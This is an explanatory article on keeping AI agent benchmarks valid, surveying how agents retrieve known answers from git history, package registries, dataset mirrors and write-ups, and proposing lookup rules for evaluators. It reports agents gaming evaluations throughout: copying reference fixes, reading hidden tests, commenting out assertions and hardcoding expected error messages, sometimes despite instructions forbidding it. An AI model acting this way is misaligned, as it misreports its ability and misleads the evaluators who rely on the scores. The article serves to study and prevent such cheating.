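# Keeping AI agent benchmarks valid when agents can search the web, repositories and version history

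## How agent benchmarks work and how answers leak into a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems and track their progress. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool such as a command-line shell, web browser or file editor, receives the output, and continues until it submits an answer. Benchmarks for agents often use tasks from public sources, such as bugs that programmers fixed years ago, security puzzles from past competitions, and exam questions in published datasets. These tasks are easy to collect and score because a correct answer already exists. But an agent with a browser or a shell may find that answer during the test and submit it, in which case the score no longer shows whether the agent can solve the problem.

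### A bug-fixing task, step by step

Most coding benchmarks follow the pattern of *SWE-bench* (2023). To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a public host for open-source code. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

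*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes a later task of this kind, which comes from a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line program for processing JSON data. The issue text describes the bug for the agent. The base commit is the saved state of the repository before the bug was fixed. The reference patch is the project's own fix, and the hidden tests determine whether the agent's patch passes. The reference patch and the tests usually come from the same part of the project's history. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) takes two consecutive commits and uses the older one as the base. Changes to test files between the two become the tests, and all other changes become the reference patch.

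The agent receives the issue text and the repository. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks in a compiler-based framework, describes a typical sequence. The harness, meaning the software around the model, builds a container (an isolated, disposable computing environment) with the code at the base commit and starts the agent inside it. The model writes commands, and the harness executes them and returns the output. When the agent has finished, the harness extracts its changes as a diff (a list of added and deleted lines), applies the diff in a fresh container and runs the tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score always reflects both the model and its harness.

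The harness also keeps the trajectory, a full log of the run's instructions, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Graders for coding tasks mostly don't use it. An agent can therefore produce the same diff and get the same pass whether it worked out the patch over forty commands or copied it from the project's website. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason copying so often goes unnoticed.

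In the jq run, the agent took the ordinary debugging step of trying to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq. But the container image dated from after the fix, so that copy worked correctly. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug, and it searched for the fix instead of working one out itself.

### A web question with a stored answer

Research questions have a simpler structure. The benchmark stores a question and a short answer, the agent searches the web and submits its own answer, and a grader, often another language model, compares the two. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an agent from the search company Perplexity calculated a wrong answer to an exam question. Its search results included a copy of the benchmark, with the correct answers, that a third party had uploaded to the dataset host Hugging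 Face. The agent compared its answer with the stored one and submitted the stored one.

Leaks are harder to spot in a search task than in a coding task, because the agent is supposed to search. Han and colleagues define search-time contamination as retrieving material that contains clues to the answer because it derives from the evaluation set itself. Finding a date in an encyclopedia is legitimate research, but finding it beside the exact wording of the test question is contamination.

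### The benchmarks that recur

Eight benchmarks account for most of the documented cases.

- SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. According to the SWE-bench website, human annotators checked that the descriptions are clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable.
- SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same format to 300 tasks in nine programming languages other than Python.
- SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories. Deng and colleagues published 731 of them, hold back 858, and keep a further 276, from the private code of startups, closed while reporting scores on them.
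- DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that its authors wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects concerned.
- Terminal-Bench sets practical jobs at a command line, such as compiling code or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) counts 89 tasks in version 2.0, each with an instruction, a container, tests and a worked solution.
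- *Cybench* (2024) takes 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to obtain a secret string, the flag.
- Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields.
- BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers. An agent may have to go through tens or even hundreds of websites to find one, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025) explains.

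### Training contamination, runtime contamination and grader gaming

A model can pass a task without solving it in several ways, and the remedies have little in common.

Training contamination means that the benchmark's answers were in the model's training data. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites tests by OpenAI in which every frontier model examined could reproduce the reference patch or verbatim details of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Such recall is hard to isolate. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models gave the right file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside the benchmark. A good part of the apparent recall may therefore come from general familiarity with how programmers name things.

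Runtime contamination occurs when an agent obtains the answer from its tools or environment during the test. It is called search-time contamination when the answer comes through web search. In one run that Jain reproduces, the agent queried GitHub for the merged pull request that had fixed the bug it was assigned in Apache Druid, a database. It asked for the names of the changed files, but the response also contained the changes themselves, and the agent then reproduced the fix. A retrieved solve is a task marked correct on which the agent found and used the known answer.

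In grader gaming, an agent passes by exploiting the scoring code, without finding the answer or doing the work. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found examples in CAISI's logs. Some agents on SWE-bench Verified had commented out assertion checks, which stop a program when a condition fails, so that the unit tests would pass.

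Evaluators disagree about which of these count as cheating, and a single run can fit more than one category. Jain mentions an agent that obtained the hidden test files and then hardcoded the exact error message the tests checked for. The distinction is still useful to anyone who runs a benchmark. Better scoring code addresses grader gaming but not copied patches, which are correct code and should pass any fair test. Cleaning the environment and restricting the network address runtime contamination, but neither can remove what a model learned in training. Ludwig and colleagues did both, and their only remaining way to counter memorised solutions was through the instructions they gave the agent.

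### Why a new task can still leak

The usual defence against training contamination relies on dates. Jimenez and colleagues proposed testing each model only on issues newer than its training data, so that the model could not have seen the solutions in training. Relying on this alone was reasonable in 2023, because their models had no tools and could not look anything up. A retrieval program picked out some files, and the model wrote a patch from those files and the issue text.

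An agent with network access can read answers published after its model's training ended, up to the day of the test. SWE-bench uses only merged pull requests, so each task's fix is already public when the task is created. For example, a model whose training ended in January may never have seen a bug that was reported in March and fixed in April, but if it takes the test in June with network access, it can look up the fix.

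Other protections against training contamination share this limit. For the open part of SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues chose repositories under copyleft licences such as the GPL to deter companies from training on the code. These licences do not stop an agent from opening a repository's web page. *SWE Atlas* (2026) had experts write new problem statements, but the solution code was already public. Its harness needed internet access to run, and the paper acknowledges that an agent could look up the reference solution online.

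DeepSWE goes further, since no project ever received its solutions. Even so, the answers stay out of reach only until someone publishes them. *TensorBench* warns that descriptions, tests, trajectories and successful patches can end up in later training data, and a browsing agent can usually open a page that a training crawler can collect.

### Where the answer can sit

Dataset hosts are the most direct source of leaked answers because they store questions and answers together. Hugging Face lets owners require users to request access to a dataset, but Han and colleagues note that anyone granted access can upload an unrestricted copy. Coding benchmarks have mirrors too, and one agent in Jain's sample came across a SWE-bench mirror page that showed both the hidden tests and the reference patch.

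Once a bug in open-source software is fixed, the project's public site has the merged pull request, the discussion around it and the repaired source files. Package registries, the servers from which programmers install libraries, also have the fix in newer releases. Hamin and Edelman found agents that got the corrected code by installing a newer release of the software they were supposed to fix. Evaluators easily overlook this route because installing packages is a normal part of programming.

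Write-ups contain test material that the official sources leave out. Competitors publish walkthroughs of security challenges, and in the CAISI logs, some agents working on Cybench searched for these walkthroughs and for the flags themselves. Research papers print sample questions from datasets, and personal blogs repeat them.

Answers can also leak through the files that evaluators put in the container. A copied repository normally includes its version history in a folder named `.git`, which contains the later commits, including the fix, unless someone has removed them. Deleting the visible branch is not enough, because git keeps deleted commits for a while. In another of Jain's examples, an agent found the fixing commit in this folder, displayed it, and applied it with a single command.

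Stray files are the least predictable source of leaked answers. The jq program in the opening example was one. Endor Labs, a software security company, describes another from a task involving Mako, a Python template library. The instructions expressly ruled out using web search or git history to recover an existing patch. A folder left over from automated testing held an installed copy of Mako with the flaw already fixed, and the agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, imported that copy and printed the source code of the relevant function. Ludwig and colleagues also watch for searches of package caches, where installers keep downloaded files.

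Cutting off network access blocks only the websites and registries, and cleaning the repository removes only the version history and stray files.

### From SWE-Bench+ to the reports of 2026

The task itself can also contain the answer. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, October 2024) examined 251 patches by GPT-4, running in a harness called SWE-agent, that had passed SWE-bench tasks according to the logs. Three authors independently compared each patch with the reference patch and read the issue behind it. In 82 cases (32.67%), the issue report or the comments below it spelled out the solution. For example, issue 16669 of sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, contained the exact code. In another 78 cases, the patch was wrong, incomplete or in a different place from the real fix, and the tests were too weak to catch it.

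Only 91 passes remained, and the share of tasks resolved fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. Leaked solutions accounted for 82 of the 2,294 tasks, or 3.6 percentage points, which is less than half of that fall. Human screening had not removed all the leaks either. On SWE-bench Verified, 37 of the same agent's 112 passes were on tasks with the solution in the issue or its discussion.

The 32.67% measures how often an answer was available to the model, so it is an upper bound on how often the model copied one. The figure also depends on whether the model sees the comments on an issue. Aleithan and colleagues count them as part of what the model receives, whereas Epoch AI lists only the issue's title and body for SWE-bench Verified. A solution that appears only in a comment cannot leak through a harness that withholds comments. Aleithan and colleagues then built a new set from issues dated November 2023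 to August 2024, with no solutions in the text, and the same agent resolved 0.55% of them. Some of that drop may reflect harder tasks.

In 2025, attention moved from the text of the task to the agent's tools. A review by NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, mentions that the evaluation organisation METR observed models that altered scoring code or accessed stored answers. Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published their study of search agents in August. Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents reading a project's later changes in its git history. At the end of November, Hamin and Edelman described their findings from CAISI's logs.

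Reports from 2026 cover newer models and more benchmarks. Anthropic revised the BrowseComp scores of its model Claude Opus 4.6 after a better detection method found answers that the first check had missed. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Datacurve reported in May that the containers for SWE-Bench Pro, a competitor to its own DeepSWE, included the full git history. In June, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examined agents that carry out long web investigations by themselves. Jain's audit of coding runs came from Cursor, which tested its own model alongside its rivals' models. In September, Ludwig and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia examined three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE.

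## Deciding what the agent may look up

An agent that runs `git log --all`, which lists the commits on every branch of a repository, may be trying to understand unfamiliar code or looking for the fix, and the command is the same in both cases. Whoever runs the benchmark therefore needs a written rule on what the agent may consult before deciding which leaks to close and which passes to discount. CAISI found no clear rule of this kind for SWE-bench Verified. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI staff had been running the benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and they learned of the difference only by reading the other evaluators' transcripts.

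### The rules in use

Hamin and Edelman give the broadest definition in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, where a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. CAISI's more practical test for looked-up answers is that the agent's information must not go beyond what the evaluator intended and what the realistic setting would offer. For example, many walkthroughs for Cybench challenges appeared only after the competitions had ended, so the contestants could not have read them. The model's motive doesn't matter. CAISI's *Background* explains that a measurement loses validity when a model violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt didn't prohibit what the model did.

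The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, defines cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* as an action that is out of scope or explicitly disallowed, taken to reach the goal through a shortcut. This definition suits AISI's security tasks, which require hacking but have a defined scope. It is less useful for tasks whose scope nobody has written down.

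Terminal-Bench distinguishes reward hacking by a model from cheating by the people who submit it. A model is reward hacking when it exploits a loophole to pass without showing the intended ability, usually by finding a solution online. Submitters are cheating when they alter the benchmark to an agent's advantage or give the agent task-specific information. The company OpenBlock cheated by storing encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. ForgeCode's case is harder to classify. Its agent begins by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench lists the case under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking, a score of zero on those runs.

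Two papers from autumn 2026 set rules specifically for repositories. Ludwig and colleagues let the agent inspect the base commit and its ancestors. The agent may not consult later commits or the project's public site for any purpose, even to check a patch it has already written. It also may not write code from memory of the project's real fix, though it may reason about what that fix might look like.

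Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, also rules out information from after the base commit, but makes two exceptions. Routine browsing of the full history counts as honest even if later commits turn up, because the agent was not looking for them. Recall from training also counts as honest, because the model already had the knowledge when the run began. Gui grades everything else by how far it departs from ordinary engineering. Reading later commits to find the fix is low severity, digging through git's raw storage for commits that no branch points to is high, and searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests is critical.

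Another option is to check only the agent's results and ignore its behaviour. SWE-bench (2025) describes a script that compares submitted patches with the reference patches and treats a submission as suspicious when a high percentage match exactly.

### One run, seven verdicts

Suppose an agent has to fix a rounding error in a function that formats prices, and the evaluator forgot to remove the commits made after the base commit. The agent runs `git log --all` to get an overview, and the output includes one of these commits, with the message "Use half-even rounding in format_price". The agent doesn't open the commit, but it writes its own patch with half-even rounding, which resembles the reference patch and passes the hidden tests.

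| Rule | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Would the information exist in the real setting? | Contaminated, if the message helped |
| AISI | Was the action out of scope or disallowed, and a shortcut? | Depends on the task's written rules |
| Terminal-Bench | Did the model show the intended ability? Did the submitter interfere? | Reward hacking, if the message supplied the idea; no cheating by the submitter |
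| Ludwig and colleagues | Did the agent list or read commits outside its own past? | Successful cheating |
| Gui | Was the agent looking for the later fix? | Honest |
| Jain | Did the agent retrieve the known answer? | Probably not, since it never opened the patch |
| SWE-bench | Does the patch match the reference exactly? | No match |

In a similar case from CAISI's logs, Claude Opus 4 searched a repository's history for a string connected with the tests and found a later commit that changed the test logic. CAISI reported finding no run in which the model viewed the actual solution to its task.

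If 30 runs out of 100 went like the rounding example and the other 70 consulted nothing, the cheating rate would be 30% under Ludwig and colleagues' rule and zero under Gui's. If the agent had run one more command to open the commit and read the fix, Gui would instead call it future mining, the lowest of the three grades, and Jain's auditor would probably count it as a retrieved answer.

Whether recall from memory counts as cheating makes as large a difference in real runs. Ludwig and colleagues ran three models on SWE-bench Multilingual with the network off and no instruction about originality, and their LLM judges found successful cheating in 23.9% to 34.0% of runs. Nearly all of it was recall, and the judges found other successful cheating in at most 0.3% of any model's runs. Gui's rule allows recall, so applying it to the same logs would give a cheating success rate close to zero. The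 rate of attempted cheating would stay high under either rule, because the agents kept trying to download the fix even though the network was off.

One of Gui's tasks asked for a repair to the build configuration of FFmpeg, a video-processing program. Every model queried the installed packages, which is on the list of critical violations. Gui then reclassified these queries as ordinary engineering, because inspecting the build setup is part of that repair. They were the only behaviour flagged for Claude Opus 4.8 in 20 tasks, so its number of flagged tasks fell from one to zero.

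### Motive and memory

Some of these verdicts depend on why the agent ran a command. Ludwig and colleagues told their judges to accept a plain listing of branches only if the agent's reasoning shows no intent to cheat, and Gui's exception for browsing depends on what the agent was trying to find. The log sometimes shows the agent's intent. In a run that Gui reproduces, GLM-5.3-Flash failed to download the project's current source file and then ran `git log --all`, after writing that it wanted to check for "later upstream commits".

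But AISI found that models frequently wrote no reasoning about the action that counted as cheating. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described the action as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood what was allowed. A rule about what the agent may look up is easier to apply, because an auditor can check which commits and pages the agent opened without guessing at its reasons.

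Benchmark designers also need to decide whether an agent may use fixes it remembers from training. A remembered fix inflates a score just as a downloaded one does, because a model can't remember fixes for bugs that haven't been reported yet. That is a good reason to measure recall, but a ban on it is hard to enforce because a judge has to infer recall from what the agent writes. Ludwig and colleagues compared their judges with human annotators on 100 runs by one model, with the network off and no instruction to produce an original solution. The judges and annotators agreed on whether cheating had succeeded in only 70% of the runs.

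CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce, and only those. By that standard, the instructions should ban recall only if the evaluator can reliably detect it. Otherwise, it seems better to treat recall as training contamination and report it separately from what the agent looked up.

### Real engineers look up fixes

One objection to all of these rules is that programmers routinely look things up. An engineer who hits a bug in an old release will check whether a newer release fixed it, and employers wouldn't call that cheating. On this view, an agent that finds the merged pull request has shown good judgement, and a test that penalises the agent for this measures an artificial skill.

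CAISI accepts that full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's ability on certain tasks. Jain also accepts that broad access may be part of the task when an evaluation tests how well agents use the context of a real codebase. Carrying an existing fix over to an older version is real maintenance work, so a benchmark could reasonably test it.

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use old bugs as stand-ins for new ones, which have no existing fix to find. The engineer who wrote the reference patch could not copy it from a later version of the project, and CAISI notes that agents doing real work likewise cannot peek ahead at how someone else solved the exact problem. A score earned by finding old fixes is therefore poor evidence that the agent can fix new bugs, even if the search was sensible. Allowing such searches is reasonable when a benchmark openly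 tests maintenance with the fix available, but not when readers take the score to mean that the agent can repair a bug nobody has solved before.

Comparing a benchmark with real work can also justify a looser rule. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a known software vulnerability. CAISI's old prompt limited the agent to the information, files and machines provided. CAISI staff decided this was too strict, because human vulnerability researchers often download a program's source code to study it. The new prompt allows that, but forbids looking up detailed analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. CAISI also saw agents use the internet legitimately to install packages, read documentation and consult FactorDB, a database of factored numbers, in cryptography challenges. Forbidding these uses can make a model look weaker than it would be in practice.

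Vague rules are also a problem because models interpret them differently. CAISI warns that loopholes in effect penalise the models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. The clearer prompts also led CAISI's transcript reviewers to raise fewer false alarms. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks describes internet access as a particularly consequential decision because it can introduce contamination.

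### When searching is the task

A research benchmark cannot forbid searching, so its rule has to separate acceptable sources from unacceptable ones. The hard case is the article that the question writer worked from. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* counts finding that article as a leak, even if it doesn't state the answer in the benchmark's stored form, because it narrows the search and lets the agent skip some of the reasoning. Han and colleagues' definition suggests that it isn't a leak, because the article does not derive from the evaluation set.

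What the agent may look up depends on what the question is meant to test. The medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* often require several steps of reasoning, and a source passage may supply some of those steps. A BrowseComp question tests whether the agent can find a hard-to-find fact, so the agent succeeds by reaching the page that contains it. It would be odd to penalise the agent because the question's author had used the same page.

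There is little evidence that context without the answer raises scores. On the medical benchmark MedMCQA, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch correctly answered 61.74% of the 115 questions for which it had retrieved the question's wording or context but not the answer. It scored 84.37% where its searches had returned only suspicious web addresses, such as those of dataset hosts. These figures don't settle how much a source article helps. Harder questions may lead to longer searches, which could explain the lower score. The detector also looks for text shared with the question, so it will catch a copy of the question more readily than an article the question writer had paraphrased.

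Designers who want to test knowledge or reasoning can remove some easily searched questions before the test. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes how the benchmark's makers flagged each question that a model answered correctly with search tools but missed without them, then checked the flagged questions by hand and removed any that were easy to find on the web. For a benchmark of search ability, the same filter would remove only the easy questions, and the lookup rule should allow source articles but forbid copies of the benchmark.

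### A rule to publish

Jain recommends deciding first what behaviour to measure, then designing the harness around it and reporting the setup with the results. CAISI wants benchmark developers to publish a list of permitted tools and the rules for the prompt, so that different evaluators run the same test. It puts its own rules in clearly labelled blocks that contain no hints about the task.

The wording below is for a benchmark built from bugs with public fixes. It leaves out recall, for the reasons above. It covers accidental finds because an agent can come across a later version during ordinary debugging, as happened in the jq run. Evaluators who run the test offline should drop the sentence about installing software, and those who don't review every log should change the last sentence.

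> This task measures whether you can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet. You may read the files in the repository, the starting commit and all earlier commits. You may install other software and read its documentation. You may not consult any later version of this project, whether in commits, pull requests, packages or copies on this machine, or any discussion of the fix. You may not look for the hidden tests or for copies of this benchmark. These limits apply even if you only want to check your work. If you come across such material by accident, do not use it, and mention it in your final message. We review the log of every run and count any run that uses such material as a failure.

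For a benchmark that tests search, the rule can be shorter:

> You may search the web and use any source, including the article a question is based on. You may not open copies of this benchmark or pages that reproduce its questions or answers. If a search result shows you one, do not use it, and mention it in your final message. We review the log of every run and mark any answer taken from such a page as wrong.

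## Checking whether the answers can be found on the web

A designer who forbids copies of the benchmark still needs to know how many of its answers are on the web and how often agents find them. Searching for the questions by hand can show which answers are online, but not how often agents find them, because an agent may never open a page that a person can find in seconds. To measure this, researchers have run search agents on existing question sets and recorded the pages the agents retrieved.

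### Copies on Hugging Face

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions, which each agent answered four times. The researchers logged every source and marked a question as contaminated if a retrieved web address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

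On Humanity's Last Exam, each agent retrieved such an address for about 3.4% of the questions (80 to 86). The rates were 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. The paper's summary figure of about 3% fits Humanity's Last Exam best.

Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on the contaminated questions of Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. There was no such gain on GPQA. Because the contaminated questions may have been easier or harder than the others to begin with, Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Sonar Deep Research's accuracy also fell on GPQA, where the comparison with other questions had shown no gain.

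If that 15% means percentage points, Hugging Face copies added about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (15 points on 3.4% of the questions). That is too little to reverse even the 2.2-point lead of OpenAI's o3 over its o4-mini, which the paper cites as an example of a close ranking.

Hugging Face was probably not the only source of leaks. Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA stayed well above the scores without search but fell below their usual level, so pages published after the release must have helped. Some of those pages may be copies or discussions of the questions, but others may be new research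 that an agent can legitimately use. The date filter could also miss pages with no recorded date. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many other leaks there were.

The address check also misses copies on other sites and copies stored under an unrelated name. Its result depends on the search tool as well. Han and colleagues tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI too, but they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that several of the tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, a designer who tested only those agents would have found almost none of the copies that were there.

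### Six medical question sets

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* looks beyond a single host. Most of its results come from Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose logs show every search and page visit, on 6,803 questions from six medical and biological sets. The paper distinguishes three kinds of leak:

- Metadata leakage: the search results include a web address that suggests a copy of the benchmark or an exam-preparation site, whether or not the agent opens it.
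- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page with the question's wording or its source passage, but without the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent opens a page with both the question and the correct answer.

A page counts as metadata leakage if its address matches a pattern on a list, and as question-context leakage if it shares a long enough stretch of text with the question. An LLM judge identifies explicit answers. In human checks, it raised few false alarms but missed about one leak in six on one set. The table counts each question once, under its most serious leak.

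| Question set | Year | Questions | No leak | Metadata only | Question or context, no answer | Question with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 872 | 351 | 16 | 34 (2.7%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 382 | 114 | 6 | 42 (7.7%) |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 533 | 934 | 115 | 507 (24.3%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 1,456 | 971 | 0 | 23 (0.9%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149-question subset | 2025 | 149 | 77 | 66 | 3 | 3 (2.0%) |
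| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 203 | 81 | 5 | 9 (3.0%) |

Metadata leakage is by far the most common kind and the least informative about the score. The address patterns used to detect it include all of GitHub and ordinary words such as "question" and "test", so a normal article about a blood test could match. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with metadata leakage than on those without it.

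Finding explicit answers had a much larger effect. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the MedMCQA questions whose answers it had found, and all three such questions from Humanity's Last Exam. According to the paper's introduction, accuracy after an answer leak is over 95% regardless of difficulty, but the paper's results for MedXpertQA show 17 of 23 correct (74%). This is still far above the agent's 41% on the whole MedXpertQA set.

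The logs also show that the agent usually adopted a leaked answer within one step of retrieving it. On MedQA, its provisional answer was correct 8% of the time at the step where it retrieved the leaked answer and 90% of the time one step later. On MedMCQA, the figures were 19% and 79%. These jumps somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong. The agent sometimes needed another step or two because the website listed the answer options in a different order, which misled it at first.

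The researchers also used survival analysis, which models how soon an event happens. Depending on the question set, an agent that had retrieved the answer was 2.2 to 8.9 times as likely to reach a correct answer at any given step as one that had not. The highest figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam and rests on very few cases. Pages with the question but no answer were a useful warning sign. On four of the five sets the researchers could analyse, an agent that had opened such a page was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the explicit answer at a later step.

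To see whether other agents behave the same way, the researchers gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial products. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for nine, and Valyu for none. Tongyi DeepResearch had found answers for only 2.7% of the full set, so the measured exposure depends heavily on which agent searches.

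However, the 60% figure is a poor measure of score inflation. Gemini Deep Research could already answer nearly all the questions without search, scoring 97%, and search as a whole raised its score by only two points, to 99%.

Valyu's result was clean apparently because it searches selected collections such as PubMed, an index of medical papers, rather than the open web. This restriction doesn't prevent leaks when the questions come from a collection it searches. When the researchers gave Valyu 100 questions from PubMedQA, a set built from PubMed abstracts, they found leaks in 65, according to the paper's appendix (the main text says 78%).

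### Where the 4% figure comes from

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports that leaks can inflate performance by up to 4%, which is its best-known figure. The figure refers to the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and appears to be the difference between the score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and the score on the 77 without metadata leakage (20.78%).

Only three of the 149 answers leaked. The agent answered 37 questions correctly, including those three. If it had missed all three without the leaks, it would have answered 34 correctly and scored 22.82%, so the detected leaks added at most 2.0 points.

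The rest of the difference comes from the 66 questions with only metadata leakage, of which the agent answered 18 correctly (27%). Leaks that the judge missed may explain some of this, but so could chance. The agent scored 8.4 points higher on the 72 questions with some kind of leak than on the 77 without, and with groups this small, the standard error of that gap is about 7 points.

The method is flawed, because the same subtraction gives an implausible result for MedMCQA. The agent scored 87.34% on the whole set and 90.24% on the questions without metadata leakage. This would mean that leaks lowered its score by 2.9 points, even though it found the answers to 507 questions and got nearly all of them right.

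The two scores come from different questions, and the paper assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally difficult. They may not be, because an agent tends to search longer when a question is hard, and a longer search is more likely to turn up a copy. Suppose a set has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and an agent answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Suspicious pages turn up for 20 easy and 60 hard questions but have no effect on its answers. The agent will score 45% on the questions with such pages and 70% on the others, as if the leaks had lowered its score by 25 points. The bias can also make leaks appear to raise scores, because a question that mentions a rare name is easy to research, and a search for that name is also likely to bring up a copy of the question.

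Running the same questions with the leak open and then closed avoids this problem. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Glasseek* with five open search agents on BrowseComp. One of them, Agents-A1, had leaks on 11.2% of the questions. It answered 91.6% of these correctly with the leaks open and 46.5% with them closed. Closing the leaks lowered its overall score by 5.1 points, from 63.4% to 58.3%. The other four agents lost between 0.1 and 2.7 points.

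These results also show that questions with leaks can be harder or easier than the rest. With the leaks closed, Agents-A1 scored 46.5% on its leaked questions and 58.3% overall, so its leaked questions were harder than average. Another agent, Apodex-mini, scored 76.2% on its leaked questions and 64.1% overall, so its leaked questions were easier. Apodex-mini had leaks on only about 42 questions, and it answered about two fewer of them correctly with the leaks closed, which may be random variation between runs.

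### Write-ups of security challenges

Few of the agents that looked for Cybench walkthroughs passed because of them. CAISI found four passes in which the agent had taken the solution from an online write-up, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It found none by the other models in the sample, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Human reviewers confirmed all four cases, but the automated search that selected logs for them may have missed others. The number of attempts also varied between models, so these counts are weak evidence that GPT-5 does this more often than o3.

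A later audit with newer models, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), found a similarly low rate. It examined 1,056 runs, drawn from four benchmarks, in which an agent had obtained the correct flag. Only 17 (1.6%) involved memory or outside lookup. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target system of a Cybench challenge, so it found the organisers' published write-up and took the flag from there. In another 151 runs, the flag was openly visible in the challenge environment, a problem that searching the web for answers would not reveal.

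Agents can look up answers far more often on an older benchmark. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to an existing agent and tested it on NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The agent's success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag directly. In one run, the agent installed a public software package that contained the benchmark and all its flags.

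Part of the contrast with Cybench comes from the setup. Lee and colleagues had their agent begin every challenge with a web search, as human contestants often do, whereas the agents in CAISI's logs had to decide to search on their own. Search also has legitimate uses, so leaked solutions may not account for the whole gain.

### Why some sets leak more than others

More of the answers to older benchmarks are on the web, mainly because people have had more time to copy them. Some kinds of question are also copied far more than others. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, measured this copying for six multiple-choice benchmarks. They searched Bing for each question together with its correct answer, then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. They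 were studying training contamination, but an agent that can search the web can reach the same pages.

The study found matching web pages for 45.8% of C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and 29.1% of MMLU, which also consists largely of exam questions, but for only 1.1% of Winogrande, whose questions people wrote from scratch. Most of the matching pages contained the answer as well as the question. Over about three years, exposure of the exam-based sets grew by up to 21 percentage points, while Winogrande's grew by 0.2. Students share exam questions and preparation sites collect them with answers, but few people have any reason to repost a Winogrande question.

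The medical results fit this pattern. MedMCQA comes from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India, and its questions appear on many preparation sites. The agent found answers to 24.3% of its questions, compared with only 2.7% for MedQA, even though MedQA is two years older. The copies on preparation sites are probably not the only cause, because the agent also searched longer on MedMCQA, averaging 16 steps per question compared with fewer than seven on MedQA.

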